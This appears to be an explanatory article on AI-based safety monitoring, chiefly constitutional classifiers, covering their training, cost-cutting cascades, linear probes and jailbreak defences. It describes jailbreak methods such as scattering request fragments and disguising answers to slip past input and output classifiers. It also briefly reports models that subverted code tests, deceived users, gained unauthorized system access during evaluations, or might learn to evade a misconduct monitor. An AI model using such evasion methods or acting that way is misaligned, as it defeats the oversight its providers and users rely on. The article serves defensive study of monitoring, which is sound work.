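# Using AI models to monitor deployed AI: constitutional classifiers and the problem of scale

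## What it means for one AI model to watch another

In AI monitoring, automated systems, most of them AI models, read what people ask a deployed AI model, what it answers and what it does, and flag whatever looks dangerous. The deployed model is called the guarded model, and the system that reads its traffic is called the monitor. Many monitors are classifiers, which score how likely each piece of text is to belong to a defined category, such as "harmful".

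The best-documented kind of monitor is the constitutional classifier, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced in January 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers trained on synthetic examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One entry might permit explaining high-school chemistry while another forbids purifying restricted chemicals. Much of the public evidence about monitors comes from Anthropic's reports on its own product.

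### Why refusals are not enough

Providers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training holds up badly against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. In the announcement of its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of them on its own and over 95% with classifiers added. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the 14% figure reflects performance under skilled attack and is a poor guide to everyday use. Anthropic also wrote the test, so it is unclear how well the classifiers would block attacks the company had not thought of.

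The researchers worried most about the universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that defeats a model's safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. Sharma and colleagues consider someone without training who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. That person must complete many steps, needs specific detail at each one, and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a single leaked answer is of little use to them. A technique that works on nearly every question in effect gives them a model with no safeguards. For this reason, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report on the first deployment, excludes single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula of a nerve agent, from what the classifiers are meant to block.

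A separate monitor is also easier to change than the model it guards. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released that month. Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

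People cannot do this reading themselves. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that its classifiers handle trillions of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 25,000 working years to read one trillion of them. People are also too slow to check an answer before the user sees it, because the answer reaches the user while the model is still generating it. And many customers do not want a provider's staff reading their conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme that keeps the traffic needed for misuse detection in cloud storage that the customer controls. Human reviewers read the small share of traffic that a monitor has already flagged.

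### Misuse and misconduct

Misuse is something the user does, such as asking for help with a pathogen or a piece of malware, while misconduct is something the model does that neither its user nor its provider wanted. Milder cases of misconduct are familiar from programming work. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that subverted the tests meant to check their code, deceived users, or gave up when a problem was too hard. More serious cases include three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had left internet access open.

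Monitoring for misuse and monitoring for misconduct call for different assumptions. With misuse, the opponent is a person writing prompts, and the guarded model's own refusals help the monitor. With misconduct, the guarded model is the suspect, and it also produces much of the transcript (the full record of a conversation or run) that the monitor has to judge. The model may also learn from being monitored. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that when the company built a misconduct classifier for its training environments, it had to adapt the design to avoid rewarding a model for evading the classifier. Constitutional classifiers were a response to misuse. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a rewritten constitution could cover misaligned models too, but they tested their classifiers only on questions about weapons.

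### What a monitor reads and what a flag sets off

The simplest monitors check the input before the model answers, or the output as it appears. Checking them separately leaves a gap, because some answers look innocent without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) closed part of this gap with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the output together with the input that produced it. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks also cover stored memory, connected services, web search results and files, so a flag can come from text the user never wrote.

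Newer models produce more for a monitor to read. Many write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this chain of thought can reveal an intention that the final answer conceals. Monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). An agent, a model that carries out a task through many actions such as running code or using websites, also leaves a record of its tool calls, the commands it issues to other software. A monitor can also read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word, using a very small classifier called a linear probe. A probe takes almost no extra computation because the guarded model has already produced the activations, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use one.

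The consequences of a flag, even a mistaken one, range from a changed answer to the loss of an account. The provider's system may quietly add instructions that steer the answer, stop the answer altogether, or hand the request to a weaker model. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes sending flagged Fable 5 requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notifying the user. A flag can also alert a member of staff, or lead to a warning or a ban. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Those bans cover every breach of its terms, including use from unsupported countries, so the total doesn't measure what the monitors caught.

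### Blocking and after-the-fact monitoring

A blocking monitor can stop an output or action before it takes effect. For example, the output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built estimates at every token whether the finished answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off when the estimate crosses a threshold.

An after-the-fact monitor reads stored traffic, so it can only prompt action later. Anthropic uses one in which a model summarizes each interaction and the system then analyzes an account's summaries together for signs of trouble. An automated influence operation may show up only at that level, because none of its requests has to look like a violation on its own.

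Blocking monitors have to be fast and cheap to run, which limits how well they can perform. Anthropic found that after-the-fact monitors, which don't have those constraints, perform better. However, they cannot intervene right away in a specific case, and they need stored traffic to analyze. With Fable 5, the company began requiring that all traffic on its most capable models, including business customers' traffic, be stored for 30 days.

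How much the delay matters depends on the harm. A spam campaign runs for days, so an account ban can still end it, but an agent that breaks into a server has already done so by the time anyone opens the transcript. Before the July 2026 incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward. Anthropic says it has since added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape from a test environment before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

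### Four rates

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that it flags, and the base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

Only the flag rate can be measured directly from live traffic. The other measures require knowing which cases were bad, and nobody knows that about the cases the monitor missed, so recall has to be estimated from tests. Published reports blur these terms. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for their system, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the same figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The difference matters little here because nearly all traffic is harmless, so a system that flags 0.05% of all traffic can flag at most about 0.05% of harmless traffic. But the figure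 does not measure recall, since a monitor that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of zero. When the base rate is low enough, even a very accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms.

### From a paper to general use

The January 2025 paper covered two systems. A prototype withstood more than 3,000 estimated hours of red teaming (paid or official attempts to defeat a safeguard in order to measure it), but it refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing power to be practical. A later version increased the cost of running the guarded model by 23.7% and the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

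Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need the classifiers, and called the deployment a precaution.

In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues published a redesign built as a cascade. A linear probe screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a monitor that uses more computation. Anthropic puts the system's added computation at roughly 1%.

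Anthropic used classifiers more widely that summer. Fable 5 launched in June with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. On average they fired in less than 5% of sessions. That figure is an upper limit and counts whole sessions, so it is not directly comparable with the redesign's 0.05%, but the new classifiers were clearly set to flag much more, and Anthropic said at the time that they would flag harmless requests too. In August the company rewrote the biology constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related handovers to the weaker model by about 85% in its own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

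### Six things that "scaling" can mean

Whether monitoring scales is really six questions, and a provider can do well on one while failing another.

1. More traffic. Every exchange costs something to screen, so the bill grows with use even if nothing else changes. A monitor as large as the guarded model could come close to doubling the cost of each answer.

2. More flags for people to review. At a steady flag rate of 0.05%, a million exchanges produce 500 flags and a billion produce 500,000. Providers cannot hire reviewers at that pace. In its safety roadmap Anthropic has set itself a target of January 2027 for a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

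3. More determined attackers. The more a model can do, the more a way past its safeguards is worth, and attackers can automate too. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons it ran against its biological-weapons classifiers. The system took one to two days where the human contests had taken weeks to months. Outsiders would work under worse conditions, with the risk of losing their accounts along the way, but the direction is clear enough.

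4. More kinds of harm, and longer tasks. Each new category needs its own rules and brings its own hard cases. Making a live vaccine, for instance, means growing the very pathogen it protects against. Long tasks add a different difficulty, because an agent may work through millions of tokens and the harm may lie in a sequence of steps that each look routine.

5. More places where models run. The same model may answer on its maker's website, on another company's cloud, inside a contractor's software and in an outside laboratory's test environment. A monitor protects only the places where someone has switched it on. From May 2025 to April 2026, the period in which Anthropic's researchers published their cheaper design, about 133 million exchanges on the company's contractor platforms ran with no blocking classifier for biological weapons, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor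 chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported from the company's own disclosure.

6. More capable guarded models. Each miss can do more damage. Before Fable 5, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It then found that models of the new class could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and do it better than software made for protein research. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer be certain the narrow set was enough, and launched the model with most of biology and chemistry behind the classifier. There is also the matter of comprehension. Monitors are usually smaller than the models they guard, because they have to be cheap, and a small model may at some point fail to understand what a much stronger one is doing.

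## Writing the rules and training the classifier

Building a constitutional classifier starts with writing its constitution. In Anthropic's simplest example, the constitution allows recipes for mustard and forbids recipes for mustard gas. The name comes from Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method in which written principles guide the training of the chatbot itself. Sharma and colleagues describe most of the process of building a classifier, leaving out some details for security, and publish the chemical-weapons constitution they used.

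### Two lists of rules

The list of harmful topics in that constitution is short. Its entries include acquiring, producing and formulating the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the ones the treaty controls most tightly. Another entry covers getting around export controls and suppliers' checks.

The harmless list is much longer. It includes the chemistry of cooking, batteries and high-school lab work, along with everyday topics such as gardening advice. It also includes serious wrongdoing unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing scams and counterfeit money, because this classifier is only meant to catch harmful chemistry and other safeguards have to handle other harms. Some of the everyday entries share words with the harmful list. For example, "purification of natural gas" keeps the classifier from treating the word "purification" as a sign of harm.

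Without such a list, a classifier could do well in training by flagging everything that sounds like chemistry. Sharma and colleagues tested this by retraining their classifiers without the harmless examples, keeping only a fixed pool of general benign text. Including the examples improved robustness against attacks by over 40%. The harmless examples help catch attacks because developers set the threshold to keep false alarms below some limit. If ordinary chemistry questions get high scores, developers have to raise the threshold, and more attacks then score below it. In early experiments, the team also reduced false alarms by finding harmless topics that the classifier wrongly flagged, adding them to the list and retraining.

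*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, develops the harmless categories further. It describes a free, downloadable classifier that is built the same way but screens only inputs. Its rules cover 29 harmful areas, from weapons to copyright, and 17 harmless ones, with 2,940 subcategories in all. Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and vocabulary and changes only the purpose. For example, arson is paired with fire investigation, where people also talk about accelerants and ignition points.

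The twins address what the developers call boundary false positives, which are harmless prompts that the classifier flags because they are close to a forbidden topic. Baseline false positives are ordinary prompts, unrelated to any forbidden topic, that it flags because of, say, an aggressive tone or unusual formatting. Fixing those takes a broad supply of everyday text. The developers say that earlier constitutional classifiers lumped all harmless text together, which is not quite fair to Sharma and colleagues. Their harmless list separates chemistry from everything else, although they did not match it to the harmful list entry by entry.

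The rules also determine what counts as a mistake. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases where their classifier disagreed with the labels in public test sets, and decided that the label was wrong in 51.5% of them. For example, one test set had marked a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" as harmful. But the developers were judging by their own constitution, so the figure partly reflects differences between their rules and those used to label the test sets.

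### Generating the examples

An ordinary chatbot would refuse to write much of the harmful material, so Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model, which is trained to be useful but not to avoid harm. It wrote queries across all the categories, then both harmful and harmless answers to them.

Even helpful-only models sometimes refuse or go off topic, and if a refusal is labeled "harmful", the classifier learns from a mislabeled example. Sharma and colleagues used another language model to remove the refusals. Refusals are harder to catch in other languages. HaloGuard's developers found a Swahili refusal labeled as a harmless prompt because their filter had looked for English phrases. They switched to a filter that compares the meaning of each text with typical refusals.

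The next step is augmentation, or making altered copies of the examples. Sharma and colleagues translated them, paraphrased them, varied the standing instructions given to the chatbot, and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. The meaning stays the same, so each copy keeps its label, and the classifier has to learn from the content instead of the wording.

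Augmentation can teach a classifier the wrong lesson if it is applied only to harmful prompts. HaloGuard's developers at first translated only those prompts, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated the harmless prompts too, which helped but did not solve the problem. The smaller of their two models still flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. It flagged 22.5% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and about the same share in English in the same comparison.

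It is unclear why the classifier did worst on Indic and Southeast Asian languages. The developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples, but their own figures do not support this. Harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic training data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where the classifier did far better. A provider that serves many languages would have to check each one separately.

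### Attack examples and benign text

Sharma and colleagues also generated attacks automatically. They gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and had it outline a conversation and then fill it in, which produced long, multi-turn attacks. Many attacks that seemed to succeed had not extracted an answer to the original question. Training on those made the classifiers worse, so the team kept only attacks whose results overlapped enough with what an unguarded model would have said.

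The team balanced the attacks with a nearly equal number of harmless questions about the same dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together the two sets made up less than 2% of the training examples.

The benefit of this step is uncertain. The team found that it helped the prototype, but left it out of the later chemical-weapons system because the harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories and added noise to the training data. They advise using automated attacks only if the quality is high.

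The last component is a pool of benign text that does not come from the constitution. Anthropic had contractors write these queries instead of using its customers' conversations.

### The input classifier

The input classifier is a language model that classifies text by predicting the next word. The system places the user's input inside a prompt that explains the task and ends with the unfinished sentence "The dialog was". The classifier has learned to continue with either "harmful" or "not harmful", and the probability of "harmful" can serve as its score.

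Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code or cipher. The 2025 output classifier received only the answer, so it could have missed harmful content in a coded reply. Exchange classifiers later addressed this problem more directly.

### Scoring an answer as it appears

Sharma and colleagues added a small extra layer, called a value head, to a language model so that the output classifier could produce an estimate at every token. Next-word prediction was more accurate for outputs too, but the team chose the value head because it made token-by-token scoring simpler to run.

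Training works by reducing a number called the loss. For one answer, it is:

Loss = λ · NTP(t₁, …, tₙ) + Σₖ BCE(y, pₖ), for k = 1, …, n

- t₁, …, tₙ are the tokens of the answer, and n is how many there are.
- y is the label of the whole answer, 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not.
- pₖ is the classifier's estimate, after the first k tokens, of the probability that the whole answer is harmful.
- BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the penalty for a wrong estimate. It equals −ln pₖ for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − pₖ) for a harmless one. On a harmful answer, an estimate of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and an estimate of 0.1 costs 2.3.
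- Σₖ adds up these penalties over every position in the answer.
- NTP is the ordinary next-token-prediction loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text itself. Keeping it in the sum helps the model hold on to what it knows about language while it learns to classify.
- λ is a number the developers choose, and it sets how much the NTP term counts.

In this invented example, two answers about cleaning products begin with the same three passages. One then gives safety advice, while the other drifts into content the rules forbid. The table shows the classifier's score after each passage.

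| Passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answer | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Harmful answer | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the harmless answer runs to the end, even though its score rises for a while when it mentions a hazardous substance. The system stops the harmful answer at the fifth passage, so the user sees only the first four. A threshold of 0.3 would have stopped both answers at the fourth passage.

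The example also shows a weakness in the loss. If each passage counts as one position, the penalties for the harmful answer add up to about 9.4, and 8.4 of that comes from the first three passages, which are harmless. Every position carries the label of the whole answer, so training raises the scores of harmless openings that come before something harmful. Training on harmless answers with the same opening lowers them again. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the estimate for a shared opening then tends toward 0.5. That is a reasonable forecast if half of such answers turn out to be harmful, but it leaves little room between the score of a harmless sentence and the threshold.

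### Separate scores or a running maximum

Sharma and colleagues considered two ways of calculating pₖ. The simpler one uses only the score at position k. With this method, training is stable because it corrects every position directly.

The alternative is to use the running maximum, which is the highest score so far. This is closer to how the classifier works in practice, because once the system has stopped an answer, a lower score later makes no difference. In the example, the harmless answer peaks at 0.35, and its running maximum stays there for the last two passages. This raises its total penalty from 0.94 to 1.61, so training corrects the false peak more strongly.

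The running maximum also helps when harmless and harmful answers start the same way. Suppose one of each shares a first token and continues for nine more. If the first token has the highest score in the harmless answer, that score counts at all ten positions. In the harmful answer, the next token scores higher, so the first token's score counts only once. The best score for the shared token is then 1/11, or about 0.09, instead of 0.5.

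The drawback is that training corrects only the highest-scoring position, which can make it unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore blended the two methods. Writing sₖ for the score at position k, they used:

pₖ = (1 − ω) · sₖ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₖ)

The weight ω starts at 0, so training begins with separate scores. It rises steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, after which only the running maximum counts.

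In 2026 Cunningham and colleagues tried another loss. It averages scores over 16 tokens, so a single odd token matters less. It also gives more weight to positions that look harmful, so low-scoring openings have almost no effect. This loss did better than both the plain running maximum and the blend, but the test used linear probes, so it doesn't show which loss is best for a full language model.

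Stopping an answer only helps if it happens early enough. Sharma and colleagues tested their system on 10,000 outputs from attempted jailbreaks. It blocked 96.7% of them, but a language model classified the text before the cut as already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the total. The system therefore blocked about 95.5% of the outputs in time.

### What improves a classifier

Sharma and colleagues ran several ablations, which are experiments that vary one ingredient at a time. They measured how many attacks each version of the classifier caught while holding false positives to a fixed limit.

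**Classifier size.** Of five sizes of model trained on the same data, the larger ones caught more. Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on types of attack missing from the training data.

**Amount of data.** Classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku improved substantially as the team gave them more training examples.

Using more kinds of data augmentation generally helped. The team ran this experiment with a quarter of the usual training data, so the benefit might differ at full scale.

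The best classifiers started from a model that had only learned to predict text. Starting from a model that had already been through safety training gave worse results, probably because that training had taught it a different standard of harm. Such a model may treat any talk of explosives as dangerous, even when the constitution covers only chemical weapons. Extra training to be helpful regardless of the request also made the classifiers worse.

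Output classifiers did better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones, but this is weak evidence that they cope well with new kinds of attack. The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar attacks tended to damage the guarded model's answers, and strange answers are easier to spot. Also, only the prompts were of a new type, and the output classifier never reads the prompts.

Larger classifiers also seem better at telling difficult science from dangerous science. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. The researchers conclude that the mistakes come from a lack of understanding, which better models will fix. That may be right, but they compared the sizes at a setting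 that caught only 20% of attacks, far below what a deployed classifier needs.

### Training a classifier or just prompting one

Developers could instruct an existing model to look for harmful content instead of training a classifier. A prompted classifier is ready as soon as someone has written the instructions, and developers can change the rules by editing them. Sharma and colleagues started this way but moved to fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), partly because it let them fix each weakness they found by adding data.

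The researchers compared their fine-tuned classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted in three ways: with instructions alone, with room to reason first, and with 32 worked examples. The fine-tuned classifiers used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, yet they stopped more attacks, added fewer refusals on real traffic and cost less to run. Adding more worked examples improved the prompted version, but each one lengthens the prompt, and prompting does not easily allow scoring at every token.

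*Backprompting* (Cheng, Gentile and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence from a different field. It trained a small model to detect health advice in chatbot answers. The model was right 85.3% of the time, against 81.6% for a prompted GPT-4o, OpenAI's much larger general model. The test had only 402 texts, so the gap is about 15 texts. Still, matching a model of that size is useful when the monitor has to read everything.

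Fine-tuning is the better choice for a provider with heavy traffic and stable rules. Prompting makes more sense for a new kind of harm, while the rules are still changing and there is no training data yet.

### Broad or narrow categories

A rule that restricts a broad category, such as all of virology, is easy to write and hard to evade, because a request disguised as ordinary research still falls within the category. But the rule also restricts people who do ordinary research. A narrow category avoids this problem, but the classifier then has to recognize fine distinctions that a determined attacker will try to blur.

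Sharma and colleagues give a rough idea of how many more wrongful refusals a broader constitution causes. Their improved method raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 points with the chemical-weapons constitution. With the prototype's constitution, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method had a wrongful refusal rate of about 1.74%. The two figures were measured slightly differently and the thresholds may have differed, so the broader rules may not explain the whole gap.

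HaloGuard's developers combine the two approaches by covering many subjects and dividing each one finely. They argue that a harmful category must be narrow to have a convincing harmless counterpart. "Cyberattacks" has no obvious counterpart, but a specific kind of attack can be paired with a matching kind of defense. They also define the harmless categories more narrowly for more dangerous subjects, allowing few exceptions for weapons of mass destruction and many for drugs and fraud.

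Providers can narrow a broad category after launch, as Anthropic did with biology on Fable 5. Starting broad is more cautious when a miss could be catastrophic, but biologists had to put up with the broad category in the meantime.

### Harms that nobody wrote down

A classifier learns to detect only the harms in its constitution. Sharma and colleagues note that their chemical-weapons classifiers were never meant to catch someone planning a bank robbery. Dangers that belong in the constitution but that nobody has thought of are more worrying, because neither the training examples nor the test questions will cover them.

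Anthropic says that developers can rapidly adapt a constitution to new attacks. Generating thousands of examples of a problem is quick, but someone has to identify the problem first, and careful revisions can be slow. Rewriting the biology rules for Fable 5 took several weeks and involved experts inside and outside the company. Longer lists of categories help, but even HaloGuard's 2,940 subcategories contain only what its developers and their tools came up with.

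### Synthetic text and real traffic

Prompts written by a language model tend to be tidy and explicit, whereas real users make typing errors, leave out context and change the subject. A classifier trained on synthetic prompts can learn the style of the model that wrote them. HaloGuard's developers tried to prevent this by basing each synthetic prompt on the length, tone and vocabulary of an existing one from public collections that include real conversations. They also had to correct for the generator's tendency to write longer prompts than they asked for.

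Cheng and colleagues tested how much the choice of training data matters. To make synthetic examples, they took existing texts and had a model guess what question each one might answer, then write a new answer to that question. They trained several versions of their health-advice detector and ran them on 5,000 samples of real company traffic, eight of which contained health advice. The last column below follows from the accuracy and false-positive rates they report.

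| Training data | Accuracy on the 402-text test | False-positive rate on real traffic | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human-curated data only | 81.3% | 3.88% | 1 of 8 |
| Synthetic data only | 82.1% | 2.46% | 0 of 8 |
| A mixture of the two | 75.6% | 0.70% | 3 of 8 |
| The mixture, then a second round on synthetic data | 85.3% | 2.86% | 0 of 8 |

Synthetic data did at least as well as the human-curated data here, which supports the basic idea behind constitutional classifiers. But test scores were a poor guide to performance on real traffic. The version with the lowest test score raised by far the fewest false alarms in real traffic, and the version with the highest score raised about four times as many. Health advice made up 60% of the test but less than 0.2% of the traffic, so a detector that flags freely can score well on the test and still raise many false alarms in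 use.

Cheng and colleagues present the mixture as the best setup for real traffic, but their discussion does not mention that it appears to have missed three of the eight real cases. Eight cases are too few to show which version would catch the most over time, and a provider looking for something as rare as weapons development would have even fewer to learn from. A year after the original paper, Cunningham and colleagues still listed training data that better represents production traffic as an improvement to try next.

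## Watching every exchange at a cost a provider can bear

The constitutional classifiers of January 2025 added 23.7% to the cost of running the model they guarded. At that rate, a provider that spends $100 million a year generating answers would spend another $23.7 million checking them, almost all of it on harmless conversations. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues published a redesign that needed only 3.5% as much computation as the earlier design, although the first change they made raised the cost.

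### Reading the question and the answer together

In the 2025 system, one classifier read the prompt and another read the answer, so neither saw the whole exchange. Red-teamers found two kinds of attack that exploited this. One kind scattered pieces of a harmful request through a long, harmless text, so the input classifier had little to detect. The other got the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so well that only someone who had read the prompt could tell what the answer was about.

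These attacks also make the guarded model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The researchers were not much reassured, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that lowers accuracy even less.

An exchange classifier closes the gap by judging the answer in light of the prompt. It first reads the prompt alone, as an input classifier would, then reads the answer in small batches of tokens while the guarded model is still writing. The system stores its work on the prompt so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again for every batch. Scattered requests often become visible once the guarded model starts to answer, because it tends to put the pieces together.

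The team used its existing input classifier, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, to read the answers too, without any new training. This raised total computation by 50%, because the old output classifier was a smaller model. Red-teamers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt.

### Putting a cheap classifier in front

Most exchanges do not need a strong classifier. A much smaller model can clear a question about a pasta recipe, for example. In a cascade, the small model checks every exchange and passes only those that look suspicious to a stronger classifier.

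When the first classifier in a cascade escalates a harmless exchange, the stronger classifier checks it and normally lets it through, so the user notices at most a short delay. But a harmful exchange that the first classifier clears never reaches the stronger one. Cunningham's team therefore set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of the attacks in its red-teaming records, and accepted that many harmless exchanges would go on to the second classifier.

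An earlier Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), gives the formula for what this costs:

Cost per exchange = c₁ + f · c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second classifiers, and f is the share of exchanges that the first passes to the second. Harmful exchanges are so rare that f depends almost entirely on how often the first classifier passes on harmless ones.

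In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that, so further savings had to come mainly from making it cheaper. Halving its cost would save 38% of the total, while halving the cost of the second would save only about 12%.

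The whole system used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, but the cascade accounted for only part of this reduction. The team had also rebuilt the second classifier from a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and made the surrounding software more efficient. Those changes alone reduced the second classifier's computation by a factor of about three, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. This is somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula predicts, perhaps because the inputs are all rounded.

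### A classifier that is almost free

A linear probe reads the guarded model's activations, which for each token form one long list of numbers per layer of the network. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ)

- ψₜ is the list of activations at token t. The team joined the lists from all layers into one.
- W holds the weights, one for each number in the list, and b is a constant. Training sets both.
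- zₜ is the raw score, called a logit. It is positive when the probe rates harm as more likely than not.
- σ converts the logit into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88, and a logit of −4 becomes 0.02.

Cunningham and colleagues show how little computation the probe takes using two sizes of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. By their count, the larger model has 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each, or about 188,000 per token. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number, about 377,000 operations per token. Running the smaller model as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

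The probe can be this simple because the guarded model has already interpreted the text. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of attacks when tested on about 7,000 exchanges from past red teaming. It did better than the small first-stage classifier from the earlier cascade and almost as well as the one built from Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The probe was also quick to train, since about a quarter of the training data was enough and adding more did not help. But it flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it block answers on its own.

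### Why a harmless opening should keep a low score

A probe trained to score an answer token by token has the same problem described earlier for output classifiers. The label covers the whole answer, so the score of a harmless opening drifts toward 0.5. Cunningham's team made two changes to prevent this.

The first was to average the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

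Averaging over 16 tokens stops a single alarming word from setting off the probe. If one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −2, the average is about −1.4, which is still on the harmless side. Harmful passages usually score high for many tokens in a row, so their average stays high. Much longer windows made the probe worse again. In live use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens rather than the last 16 scores.

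The second change was to the loss:

Loss = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

As before, y is the label of the whole exchange and BCE is the penalty for a wrong estimate. The new term is the weight wₜ, which depends on how harmful the probe currently rates each position compared with the others. The weights add up to 1, and the temperature τ, a constant, controls how uneven they are. With a very small τ only the highest-scoring position counts, and with a very large one all positions count equally. The team used τ = 1.

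The invented answers about cleaning products from the previous section show the effect. Treating each passage as one position and its score as already averaged, the weights are:

| Passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer, score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Harmful answer, weight | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 22.6% | 70.6% |
| Harmless answer, score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
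| Harmless answer, weight | 1.9% | 4.8% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 12.5% | 5.8% |

The three harmless opening passages produced 89% of the penalty on the harmful answer when the weights were equal, but now they produce 21%, and the first two produce almost none. The probe can give a harmless opening a low score with little penalty, as long as its score rises once the harmful content appears. If it gave every passage of a harmful answer a low score, the penalty would still be heavy, because the weights always add up to the same total.

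For harmless answers, the weighting works in the opposite direction. The false peak at the fourth passage causes 71% of the penalty, up from 46% under equal weights. That fits how the system behaves in use, where a single high score stops the answer.

The researchers did not give more weight to positions where the probe is confident in either direction, because that would have heavily penalized a confident "harmless" on the opening of an answer that later turns harmful, even though "harmless" is correct at that point.

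### Two monitors with different blind spots

When the probe's score crosses its threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines both logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives a logit of 2. If the second classifier gives −3, the combined logit is −0.25, which is a probability of 0.44. If it gives 1, the combined logit is 1.55, which is a probability of 0.82. A strong "harmless" score from the second classifier can therefore outweigh the probe's score, but a mild one may not.

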